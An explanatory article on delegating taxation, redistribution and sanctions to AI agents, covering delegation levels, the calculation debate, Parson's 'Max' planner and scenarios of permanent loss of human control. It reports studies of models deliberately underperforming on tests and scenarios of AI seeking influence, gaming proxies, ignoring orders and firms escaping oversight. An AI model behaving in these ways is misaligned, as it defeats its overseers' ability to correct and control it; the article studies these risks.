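# Delegating economic and financial control to AI systems: scenarios and governance problems

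## What delegating economic control to AI means

Delegating economic control to AI means giving an AI system authority over money or economic rules, such as the power to move income between households, set or collect a tax, or penalise a firm. A finance ministry delegates control when the system's output is binding without a further decision by a person, so that a payment stops or a debt falls due automatically. Asking a computer for a revenue forecast is not delegation, because a minister still decides. Most of the systems given this control are AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools such as payment or records systems. Most agents run on language models, AI models that learn from text, and several agents often share one job.

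No state has fully handed over such powers, but the question is now a practical one. The United Arab Emirates has adopted a strategy to bring AI agents into half of its government operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Albania has an AI "minister" for public procurement, discussed in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

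### Degrees of delegation

People can delegate economic control to AI to different degrees. The economist Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes four levels, distinguished by who decides and who sets the objective, meaning the quantity that a system works to maximise. At the first level, the AI calculates, as when a spreadsheet produces a figure and a person decides what to do with it. At the second, the AI recommends and a person approves, as with credit scoring. At the third, the AI acts within limits, making decisions to meet an objective that people have fixed, as in algorithmic trading or the pricing of online advertisements. At the fourth, the AI interprets or sets objectives itself. In public finance, it would set rules such as the tax rate as well as apply them. Korinek judges that economies are moving rapidly from the second level to the third, and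 that economists have barely begun to think about AI that does more than advise.

Strictly, delegation starts only where the AI acts, but in practice the line is blurred. An official who approves each recommendation within seconds has formal authority while the system makes the decisions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that people carry out without scrutiny. They warn that human overseers can drift into this zone, and that an organisation may then keep a person in the chain mainly to take the blame.

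A more capable system need not have more authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user, and they grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their view, a developer can choose the level for any given model. A program with access only to a calculator may run unattended, while a far more powerful one stops to ask before every step. The same model could therefore draft tax bills for an official to check or send them out itself. Tomašev and colleagues point out, however, that human checking becomes a bottleneck as the number of decisions grows. Fully autonomous agents appear in the classifications but are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

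### Three powers and their parts

Scenarios about AI and economic control mostly concern redistribution, carbon taxation and sanctions on firms. A sanction here is any penalty on a firm, such as a fine, an exclusion from public contracts or a frozen account. Each of these powers involves several tasks, and a state could delegate some of these tasks to AI and keep others.

| Task | Redistribution | Carbon taxation | Sanctions on firms |
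|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Household income, wealth and need | Tonnes emitted | The firm's conduct, from filings, inspections or transaction data |
| Assessing | Who pays, who receives and how much | Tonnes multiplied by the rate | Whether the firm broke a rule, and how badly |
| Collecting or paying | Tax deductions and benefit payments | Tax payments | Collection of the fine |
| Punishing | Penalties for false claims or unpaid tax | Surcharges for late payment | The fine, exclusion or freeze itself |
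| Hearing appeals | Disputes over income or entitlement | Disputes over tonnage or the bill | Disputes over the facts or the size of the penalty |

Singapore's *Carbon Pricing Act* (2018), as first passed, sets out one such bundle. A firm writes a monitoring plan explaining how it ensures the quality of its data, which the National Environment Agency must approve. Each year the firm reports its emissions. An accredited external auditor verifies the report, and the agency approves it, multiplies the tonnage by the rate in a schedule to the Act and serves a notice of assessment. If no acceptable report arrives in time, the agency may assess the tax on its own best judgement. Late payment costs 5% of the unpaid tax and, if the debt is still unpaid after another 60 days, a further 1% for each completed month, up to a ceiling. A firm that disputes the bill has 30 days to object in writing, and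 the agency can summon witnesses and examine them on oath. If the agency still refuses to revise the bill, the firm has 30 days to appeal to the minister, who decides the case or sets up an appeal panel, according to the Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment's *Carbon Pricing Act* page.

Two features of this arrangement matter for delegation. First, several independent bodies share the work, so the body that assesses the tax neither verifies the tonnage nor hears the final appeal. Second, the agency applies a rate it does not choose. According to the National Environment Agency's *Carbon Tax* page, the rate for 2026 and 2027 is S$45 a tonne for industrial facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. An AI that calculated the tax and sent the notice would be acting within limits, whereas one that chose the rate would be setting the rules.

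### A carbon levy run by agents

The economic case for such a levy goes back to Arthur Pigou, who argued in the 1920s for taxing activities that harm third parties. A Pigovian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and each tonne does $80 of damage. Without a tax, other people bear that cost. With a tax of $80 a tonne, the plant's owner has a reason to cut emissions wherever doing so costs less than $80 a tonne. If 400 tonnes can be cut at $50 each, the owner spends $20,000 to save $32,000 in tax. If cutting the other 600 tonnes would cost $120 each, or $72,000, the owner keeps emitting them and pays $48,000 in tax. The owner therefore makes only the cuts that cost less than the damage they prevent, and the tax office doesn't need to know the plant's costs. It needs only the tonnage and the price per tonne, which makes the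 tax an obvious candidate for automation.

Now suppose separate AI agents run the levy. One measures the chimney's emissions, another multiplies the reading by $80 a tonne and issues the bill, another fines late payers, and another hears appeals. The meter reads 10% high, showing 660 tonnes when the plant emitted 600, so the bill is $52,800, which is $4,800 too much. The plant's operator relies on its own fuel records, pays $48,000 and withholds the rest. The fining agent finds $4,800 outstanding and adds a penalty, which would be $240 at Singapore's 5% rate. The appeals agent checks the record, confirms that 660 times $80 is $52,800, and dismisses the appeal. The meter's error persists even though every later agent did its own job correctly.

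The overcharge does not change what this plant emits, because the faulty meter raises the tax on each real tonne to $88, which is still between $50 and $120. If the next batch of cuts had cost $85 a tonne, the plant would have made them, spending $85 to prevent $80 of harm. A measurement error can therefore distort behaviour as well as take money from the wrong party.

An error of 10% is realistic. Bryant and Johnson (2017), in *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions*, report laboratory tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the usual calibration method for smokestack flow meters overstated the flow by about 6%, while single-beam ultrasonic meters were off by 5% to 17%. Results in working chimneys may differ. For carbon dioxide, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) permits an uncertainty of ±10% in its loosest class of measurement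 and ±2.5% in its strictest. Such uncertainty is less worrying than a meter that always reads high, because errors in both directions partly cancel across many plants. For a facility right at Singapore's threshold, a constant 10% overstatement would cost S$112,500 a year at the current rate.

Officials can make the same mistake, and the law can make it binding. Singapore's Act taxes the emissions in the approved report, so a firm with an approved figure of 660 tonnes is taxed on 660 tonnes regardless of how much it actually emitted. But the Act also provides for an outside auditor, requires a firm that discovers an error to report it within seven working days, and lets the agency reopen an assessment for four years. A chain of AI agents has no such checks unless someone builds them in. Tomašev and colleagues expect small mismatches to spread quickly down long chains in which each agent passes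 on its instructions without examining them. They add that agents built on the same few models are likely to fail together. An appeals agent could then miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviews.

One proposed remedy is for each agent to sign a report on the work of the agent below it. In the levy, such a signature would prove that the meter reported 660 tonnes, but it would not reveal the error. Catching the error requires a second measurement from outside the chain, such as the carbon content of the fuel the plant burned. Even that may not be enough. Bryant and Johnson show that chimney readings and fuel records at American coal plants often disagree, and that it is unclear whether poor chimney measurement is the cause.

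### Four questions about governance

The plant's owner will first want to know who is accountable for the $4,800. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, answer for it and repair the harm. In the example, the maker of the meter, the supplier of the billing agent and the tax office can each blame one of the others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice a company or public body would have to bear the full liability.

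Suppose next that an engineer repairs the meter and every bill is exact. The owner can still ask what right the system has to tax the plant, and who decided that a tonne does $80 of harm. These are questions about legitimacy, the right to decide for others. A system does not gain that right by making good decisions or by having people accept them, since the owner may pay simply because a dispute would cost more than $4,800.

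A decision is reversible if someone can undo it in time and without too much loss. A refund undoes an overcharge, and Singapore's Act gives firms four years to claim one, but a refund does little for a firm that went bankrupt while its account was frozen. The delegation itself also has to be reversible, which is harder to judge in advance. If the tax office dismisses its inspectors once the agents are running, it may have nobody left who can do the work a few years later. Tomašev and colleagues describe how people who step in only for rare failures lose the everyday practice they need to handle them.

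Whether a person can catch the error depends on human oversight, which means people's ability to understand, check, stop and correct a system. Signing off the output is not enough, because an officer who sees only "660 tonnes, $52,800, approved" can check nothing but the arithmetic. More alerts would not solve this, because overseers who receive too many start to approve by habit. Tomašev and colleagues would instead let routine cases through and require a written justification or manual work when stakes or uncertainty are high. In the levy, this would fail unless an outside comparison had first marked the reading as uncertain, because the readings from a consistently wrong meter show no sign of uncertainty.

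### Objectives, proxies and whose interests count

All of this assumes that the agents do what the tax office intended, and that intention is difficult to write down. The office wants less climate damage but cannot measure damage at the plant, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It uses the meter reading to estimate tonnes of emissions, and tonnes to estimate damage. Once a system optimises a proxy, the proxy can stop tracking its target. If the office scored the fining agent by the penalties it collected, the agent would score higher with a meter that reads high than with an accurate one.

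Economists call a human version of this the principal–agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting an agent, meaning anyone who acts for you, to serve your interests when the agent knows more than you do. A hired tax collector, for example, may take bribes or avoid difficult cases. Tomašev and colleagues say most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of that kind, although they cite controlled experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognised that they were being evaluated. In their account, the more ordinary danger is that the system's objective is incomplete or has a loophole that the system exploits.

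Even a perfectly obedient agent could harm society. Korinek distinguishes direct alignment, where a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it serves society's goals. A recommendation engine that maximises engagement for its operator but polarises its users is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Better engineering can improve obedience, but Korinek recommends better institutions where interests conflict.

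For redistribution the conflict is unavoidable, because any objective has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A social welfare function is a formula that does this by combining everyone's situation into a single score. Suppose two households have incomes of $20,000 and $80,000. A tax takes $10,000 from the richer household, and $8,000 reaches the poorer one, with the rest lost to administration and reduced work. The incomes are now $28,000 and $70,000. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for equal shares towards 1 when one party has everything, falls from 0.30 to about 0.21, while total income drops by $2,000.

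This transfer fails under a formula that adds up incomes. It passes under one that adds up the logarithms of incomes, so that a 10% gain counts the same for rich and poor, and would pass even if about $7,100 of the $10,000 were lost along the way. Under a formula that counts only the poorest household's income, it passes as long as any of the money arrives. An AI could calculate all three scores correctly, but the arithmetic would give it no basis for choosing among them. Choosing the formula is the political decision, so an AI that makes that choice is setting the rules.

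### The available evidence

Researchers have studied these problems through economic theory, written scenarios, philosophical and legal argument, simulations, tests of language models and experiments with people. Records of older automated systems and the first government deployments of AI agents provide further evidence. None of this is direct evidence about an AI with full control of a tax or benefit system, because no such case exists. Simulated taxpayers cannot sue or vote, the older systems mostly followed fixed rules, and the new deployments are recent and partial. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) compile figures on AI investment, adoption and industrial robots, but these figures do not directly measure full delegation. They note that worldwide data on delegated tasks, the cost of model errors and human overrides do not yet exist.

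## Could an AI run an economy? Theory and a thought experiment

Economists argued about whether a single authority could run an economy long before AI was an option. This dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, concerned human planners and became prominent after the Russian revolution of 1917. Better computers weaken the arguments about how much a planner can calculate, but the arguments about what a planner can find out and what people are willing to reveal also apply to an AI.

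### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Mises (1920) considered a state that owns every factory, mine and machine. People there can still swap the consumer goods they receive, so a cigar might trade for five cigarettes. But nobody buys or sells coal, steel or machines, so these have no prices. Without those prices, planners could decide they want 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil, but they could not tell which way of producing the wine wastes the least.

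Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron and coal to build. Planners can list those inputs in hours and tonnes, but they cannot add hours to tonnes, so they cannot tell whether the line saves more than it costs. Market prices supply a common unit. They also show when others have a better use for the same materials, because the project then makes a loss. Mises accepted that planners could copy the last arrangement the market had reached if nothing ever changed, but he thought no real economy stands still.

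In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Lange (1936) replied that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board announces a price for each input, and state-owned firms decide how much to buy and produce at that price. The board then raises the prices of inputs in shortage and lowers the prices of those in surplus.

Suppose that at $500 a tonne firms want 120,000 tonnes of steel and mills offer 90,000. Each extra dollar cuts demand by 200 tonnes and adds 200 tonnes to supply, so the two meet at $575. The board does not know that figure, but it can follow a rule:

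new price = old price + k × (demand − supply, in thousands of tonnes)

With k = 1, the price moves from $500 to $530, $548 and about $559, approaching $575. With k = 6, it jumps to $680, drops to $428 and then climbs to about $781, landing further from $575 each time. Trial and error therefore works only if the board adjusts prices at a suitable pace.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He accepted that a mind with all the relevant facts could work out the best use of resources by logic alone, but argued that no mind has them, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory knowledge in many people's heads. A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. That knowledge soon goes out of date, and official statistics would lose it by lumping together ships that differ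 in location and condition.

Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to learn why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people on the spot, who can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices.

Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death. Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins had argued that nobody could in practice solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that planning required. Lange answered that a computer would solve them in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He admitted that in 1936 he had just assumed that trial and error would settle on the right prices. A computer has an advantage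 here because it can try wrong prices without causing the real gains and losses they would create in a market.

Lange also conceded that some problems would be too large for any computer and that only actual sales could confirm a forecast of consumer demand. He thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment because investment changes what people want, as when the television industry created the demand for television sets. For these investments, he proposed that planners calculate future prices from a stated objective, such as the largest increase in national income.

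### Incentives and unwritten knowledge

Lange's computer could solve the many equations, but it does not answer Hayek's 1945 argument, because the equations need data that people have not reported, such as what the shipper knows about the steamer. The economist Acemoglu (2023) points out that Hayek was concerned with adapting to change and creating information as well as processing information. Technical work on planning can miss this. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, for instance, takes the plan's targets as given and addresses only the computation.

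Suppose a planner asks a foundry how much metal it can cast. It can cast 1,000 tonnes a month, but the manager reports 800 to get an easier target. A faster computer would not correct the false figure. Mises argued that managers of state firms lack the personal stake that drives managers of private firms. Hayek later asked what would stop managers in Lange's system from cheating, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes two defenders of computerised planning, Cockshott and Cottrell, who acknowledged the problem in 1993, writing that people must have an interest in supplying accurate information.

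An honest foundry could still leave something out, because its best worker may judge molten metal by eye and be unable to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which says central planning failed because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", not for lack of intelligence. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* likewise rejects the claim that modern AI has made Hayek's argument obsolete.

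The tacit part may be the easiest of the three for AI to overcome, because a system that learns from recordings of skilled work can pick up some of the skill without a verbal explanation. Knowledge that does not exist yet is harder to obtain. A customer may not know whether a new tool is worth $30 until it is in the shop. Mises Wire, a site that advocates free markets, asserts that before people act there is no data to feed the computers. This fits goods that nobody has yet offered, but it is too strong as a general claim, since past purchases predict many future ones.

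Whether these difficulties rule out planning in principle remains an open question. Martinelli (2024) concludes in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that they do. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem in formal logic, but only for planners with human limits, not for an all-knowing one. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares how well the two kinds of planning allocate resources under fixed conditions. The test does not yet require either to discover anything, so Hayek's main point remains untested.

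### Parson's Max

*Max* (Parson, 2020) brings AI into the debate with a thought experiment about an AI called Max that runs the economy. Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumes that Max can perform any calculation the job requires, which removes the old dispute about computing power. Max must still collect the data from firms and consumers.

The other assumptions keep Max's world close to the present one. People choose what to buy, partly because Parson values that freedom and partly because Max learns from their choices. Goods are still scarce, so consumers have budgets and goods have prices. Many people still work, though fewer than today. People or other AI systems manage the firms, and Max controls only the dealings between firms and between firms and their customers.

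Max is supposed to improve on markets by correcting prices that leave out harm to others, as fossil fuel prices do, or benefits to others, as teachers' pay does. It is also supposed to reduce market power, a firm's ability to charge more because it has few competitors.

### Controlling quantities or prices

In the simplest design, Quantity Max, the AI tells each firm what it will receive and what it must produce. Max can calculate these quantities perfectly, so the deliveries all match. Parson still expects this design to fail, because managers know things that Max does not. The foundry's manager, for example, can use that knowledge to cut quality, divert materials, mistreat workers or dump waste. Max could issue more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having a manager. Replacing human managers with separate AI managers might not help, since these could pursue their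 own firms' interests. More computing power does not solve this principal–agent problem, because managers have reason to hide the facts that Max is missing.

Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide what to do. Suppose it sets the price of the foundry's metal at $575 a tonne, and each extra tonne costs $500 to cast. A manager who holds back 200 tonnes a month now gives up $15,000 in profit. The manager can still lie about capacity but has a reason to use it. This works only if the firm keeps enough of its profit. According to Parson, Lange's own scheme failed this condition because it taxed away the firm's entire surplus. Price Max must also stop people from trading privately at other prices, and it needs all the information that buyers and sellers would otherwise reveal by bargaining. Parson therefore asks why Max should recalculate market prices when it could observe them.

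The design Parson prefers does observe them. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy, which both can see before they commit. Parson calls this Pigovian Max because it extends the Pigovian tax from carbon to every significant harm or benefit that prices leave out. Most goods might need little correction, while fossil fuels and toxic chemicals would carry heavy taxes and health care would receive a subsidy. A political body could also set a fixed limit on pollution, and Max would find the taxes that keep emissions below it.

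Hayek's objection is weakest against this design when the tax is on carbon. He accepted that a group of experts might hold the best available scientific knowledge, and how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does is partly a scientific question. The cost of cutting emissions at a particular plant is local knowledge, but Max would not need it, as with the carbon levy.

Other harms are harder to price. Mises observed that someone planning a waterworks can include the beauty of a threatened waterfall in the accounts only through lost tourism, and must otherwise weigh it directly. Pigovian Max would have to give the waterfall a price. Parson concedes that current methods, which rely on surveys and people's behaviour, are crude, but expects Max to do better. A better survey would measure more accurately how much people value the waterfall, but it would not settle whether their willingness to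 pay is the right measure.

Market prices may also become less informative once people know that Max will adjust them. A buyer who expects Max to correct an overcharge has less reason to haggle. Parson assumes that the design would still work despite this effect, though he accepts that Max might have to calculate some prices independently to check the market's. Max would then need much of the data that the design was meant to make unnecessary.

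### Taxing rents without lost output

Parson also suggests that Max could raise revenue without discouraging any trade. Suppose two sellers will each accept as little as $60 for a chair. One has a buyer willing to pay up to $100, and the other has a buyer willing to pay only $65. A tax of $10 a chair would allow the first sale but prevent the second. The government would collect nothing from the second pair, and they would lose a worthwhile trade, which economists call a deadweight loss. If Max knew everyone's limit, it could tax the first sale $20 and the second $2, and both would go ahead.

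The money Max takes is a rent, a gain beyond what someone needs to take part. Max could also divide the remaining gain to reduce inequality, by charging poor buyers less and paying poor sellers more. Parson acknowledges that this would require examining each person's preferences closely.

The argument works for a deal someone has already found, but less well for the effort of finding one. Hayek's shipper might spend weeks looking for a half-empty steamer, and the search is over by the time there is a contract to sign. If Max takes almost all the gain, the shipper will still sign but may not bother to look next time. To avoid this, Max would have to leave the shipper enough to pay for the search, including earlier searches that found nothing, and the shipper knows better than Max how much that is.

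In a rebuttal that names Max, the site Human Progress argues that such plans ignore how property, prices and profit generate information and guide innovation. Pigovian Max keeps private property and market prices, so the objection does not defeat the whole design. It does count against heavy taxes on profit, because the hope of profit motivates the shipper to search.

### Firms that misreport

Parson thinks that much of the data Max needs from firms already exists in sensors, machine records and internal accounts. He points to companies such as Amazon, which coordinate large operations by algorithm. But companies collect those data for their own use, and they have less reason to report them accurately when the same figures determine their tax bills. Parson recognises this and relies on better sensors, penalties for lying and rules that reward honesty, though he calls the assumption that these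 would be enough "contestable".

Penalties deter false reports more effectively when detection is more likely. Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide but reports 700. With a tax of $80 a tonne, it saves $24,000. If inspectors catch one false report in ten and the owner then has to pay the missing tax, the fine must exceed $216,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If an independent sensor raises the detection rate to nine in ten, a fine of about $2,700 is enough. Max could therefore manage this kind of misreporting where it has a reliable measurement that the firm does not control.

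A firm's costs are harder to check than its smoke. Suppose a firm with no competitors makes a product for $60 and sells it for $80. If it reports a cost of $75, Max calculates a rent of $5 instead of $20. The firm could also make the report true by spending the extra $15 per unit on grander offices.

Parson compares Max's treatment of such firms to the regulation of utilities, where an authority limits profits to a normal return on capital. The more of the profit above that level Max removes, the less a firm gains by keeping its costs down, but that gain is why prices worked better than orders. Parson accepts that the line between a normal return and a rent is contested and hard to observe, and expects approximate corrections to be good enough, though that would depend on how much firms could hide.

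### Variety, innovation and liberty

Past planned economies had a reputation for dull products and little innovation. Parson suggests that Max could pay a premium to sellers of unusual goods that some people want, and could use small price changes to encourage firms to try new ones. Larger inventions are a harder problem because governments now reward inventors with patents, which are temporary monopolies, and Max's job includes removing monopoly profits. Max could instead pay inventors a wage, a prize, or a bonus each time someone uses their work.

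To set the right prize, Max would need to know what an invention is worth, which may become clear only after people have used it for years. The same uncertainty exists under a patent system, but there customers settle the value by choosing whether to buy. Parson also considers letting Max do the research itself, but worries that a steady supply of machine-made inventions could discourage human creators and ease the frustrations that lead people to seek social change.

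He finds Quantity Max unacceptable on grounds of property and liberty because it compels production and might compel labour. Pigovian Max looks more like a sales tax, which liberal states already impose. It could still put some companies out of business, and their owners might claim that the state had taken their property without compensation.

Parson is more worried about prices tailored to individuals. Max might begin by taxing employers who make their workers miserable, which many people would welcome. The same mechanism could then charge people more for being bad-tempered, having private vices or holding an unpopular religion. Because Max sets the terms on which everyone works and buys, it could control people closely without banning anything. Parson calls for explanations of decisions, independent review, and correction or compensation for mistakes. These would provide some accountability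 but would not make an unjust rule legitimate.

### Who sets the objective

A modest version of Max could perhaps do without a social welfare function by splitting the gains from each trade in fixed proportions, but it would need one if it treated rich and poor differently. Parson suggests reducing most of the choice of function to four numbers: how heavily to penalize inequality, how much weight to give the future, how cautious to be under uncertainty, and how much material consumption matters compared with things like a healthy environment. A legislature or a randomly selected group of citizens could set these numbers and revise them. Max would consult each person's own AI assistant to learn what is good for that person, as opposed to what they buy on impulse, and the assistant would pass on only the information Max needs.

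Voters can easily choose four numbers, but the effects are hard to foresee. A voter who chooses the weight on inequality decides millions of transfers without seeing any of them. Parson notes that this simplification sharply narrows democratic control over the economy. Many technical steps also lie between the four numbers and the price of bread, and companies would want to influence those steps quietly. He regards such capture as the greatest risk connected with Max's objective, because anyone who could tilt Max's decisions even slightly might gain enormous wealth or power.

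A more capable planner does not reduce this risk. Acemoglu points out that the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened because Stalin, who had enough information, used it to extract as much grain as possible, not because he failed to compute the right allocation.

### How Max might come about

Parson finds no insurmountable obstacle to Pigovian Max, given his assumptions, but he does not conclude that it is likely or that it would be good for people. A government could adopt it all at once by law, but only after years of testing. Firms that profit from pollution or monopoly would oppose that testing, as would defenders of free markets, so he thinks adoption all at once is improbable without a severe economic crisis.

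Max could instead start small, in state-owned companies or in a community that volunteers. Members could then avoid a tax by buying from non-members, unless Max also adjusted prices on trade with non-members. Parson also considers a version that would only steer investment and would compete with private banks and funds.

The state could also take over private AI systems if a few companies came to plan so much of the economy that the public found their power intolerable. Parson warns that such a takeover could bring revolutionary violence. Others worry about the concentration of power that would come first. Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees a "very real" risk of extreme economic and political concentration on the current path. The systems might also be poorly suited to public use,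 since a tool that predicts what people will buy is not trained to measure their wellbeing or the harm a product does. Parson therefore recommends large, early investment in AI built for public purposes from the start.

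## Risk scenarios: how delegated control could become impossible to take back

A government that handed economic control to a planner like Parson's Max might later want it back. Several researchers have written scenarios in which the government can't regain control. Each scenario is an argument told as a story, in which certain incentives lead from one decision to the next and readers can check each step. A good scenario shows how a bad outcome could happen even if everyone involved acts reasonably.

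A scenario cannot show how probable its path is. Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, all six happen only about 26% of the time. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, concedes that any precise picture of catastrophe will be very unlikely. Other routes could lead to the same end, so the overall risk may be higher than the chance of any single story. Scenarios can still be useful for planning. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test a policy against very different futures.

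*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people as permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and never again have a realistic way to restore it. This could happen even if people were numerous and prosperous. Depending on a machine is not enough to meet this definition. A city cannot give up electricity, for example, but its residents can still change who supplies it and on what terms.

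### Optimising what is easy to measure

Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his scenario, companies, police forces and legislatures first give more and more decisions to AI systems trained by trial and error. Such training works well for goals with quick, measurable results. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob cannot learn by trial and error whether electing her would lead to the society he wants.

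Suppose a ministry gives an AI $10 million to reduce the number of households below a poverty line of $15,000. The money could lift 20,000 households with incomes of $14,500 to the line, because each needs $500, but only 1,000 households with incomes of $5,000, because each needs $10,000. The AI therefore pays the households nearest the line and gives the poorest nothing. Officials notice and tell it to reduce the total shortfall instead. They then find that the recorded shortfall falls whenever the poorest households stop answering the survey, so they have to correct the target again.

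Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer make the repairs unaided, so they delegate them to AI systems with their own measurable targets. Eventually millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really are getting richer and the trouble looks much like ordinary lobbying. A state that stops delegating while others continue falls behind economically and militarily.

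None of this requires a hostile AI, but Christiano adds a more dangerous possibility, in which training produces systems that try to increase their own influence. Developers might not notice, because being useful is a good way to gain influence and also earns a high score in training. A war or cyberattack could then set off many failures at once, or automated institutions might ignore leaders' orders. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He is somewhat reassured that developers improve successful systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence.

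### Firms that trade without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which private companies delegate control. They buy software that reads their cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff, and companies that keep human managers start to fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade ever faster with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web.

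Each step brings financial benefits. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap, so regulators who apply competition law by looking for harm to consumers find none. In one version, the firms abandon banks for digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rapidly, and stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance.

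Some people eventually ask governments to shut the web down. By then, doing so would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them to survive. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

Critch varies whether managers or engineers automate first, and whether the banks adapt, to show that the outcome does not depend on who takes which step. Competition to produce drives every version, so fixing or closing one company would achieve little while all the others remained under the same pressure. Critch recommends reducing that pressure as well as improving the AI systems.

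How quickly competition removes people from control depends on how much their supervision slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One operates without human approval and grows by 5% a year, while the other requires it and grows by 3%. The faster firm takes about 36 years to become twice as large as its rival, which leaves plenty of time for legislation. If the rates are 30% and 10%, it takes just over four years.

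The shareholders are a weak point in the story, because a company whose software served its owners would have no reason to let them run out of water. Boards might give up supervision in stages if each wanted every firm to slow down but none was willing to go first. That explains why boards would check less, but not why the software would work against their survival. Critch explains this by assuming that the firms' real objectives are opaque and were shaped by early training in productive business practices. The scenario therefore requires the software to be misaligned, but not necessarily hostile.

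### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and the state. It argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without human participation. A state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if its rulers care little about elections.

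People could lose control to AI through ordinary decisions that aren't intended to reduce anyone's power. An employer replaces staff because AI is cheaper, a ministry lets AI draft regulations because it is quicker, and a household follows AI advice because the advice is good. Each decision makes people less necessary. The effects also reinforce one another, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which affect how much more delegation people accept. Delegation becomes too difficult to reverse once the people who want to reverse it have no work to withdraw and the institutions can run without them.

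Important work might start to drift from what people want well before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, the drift will begin while people still do part of the work.

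*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Bales proposed. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination resembles the hostile takeover of popular fiction, and the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without domination.

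### Why going back becomes difficult

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) points out that Christiano's story does not make clear why people couldn't stop the process in time. It suggests five reasons: competition, lobbying by those who profit, uncertainty about whether things are going badly, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems. Such obstacles might arise in redistribution, for example, if a ministry used AI agents to pay income transfers to ten million households.

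Human skill would decline first. If the ministry has 1,000 caseworkers, stops hiring and loses 5% of them each year, fewer than half remain after 14 years. People learn to judge hard cases by handling routine ones, so automating the routine work also ends the supply of future supervisors, a problem that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls the "Missing Junior Loop". Experienced staff may speed up the loss by turning their knowledge into training data. The ministry could prevent this by reserving some cases for people, but it would have to pay them for work that the agents do more cheaply.

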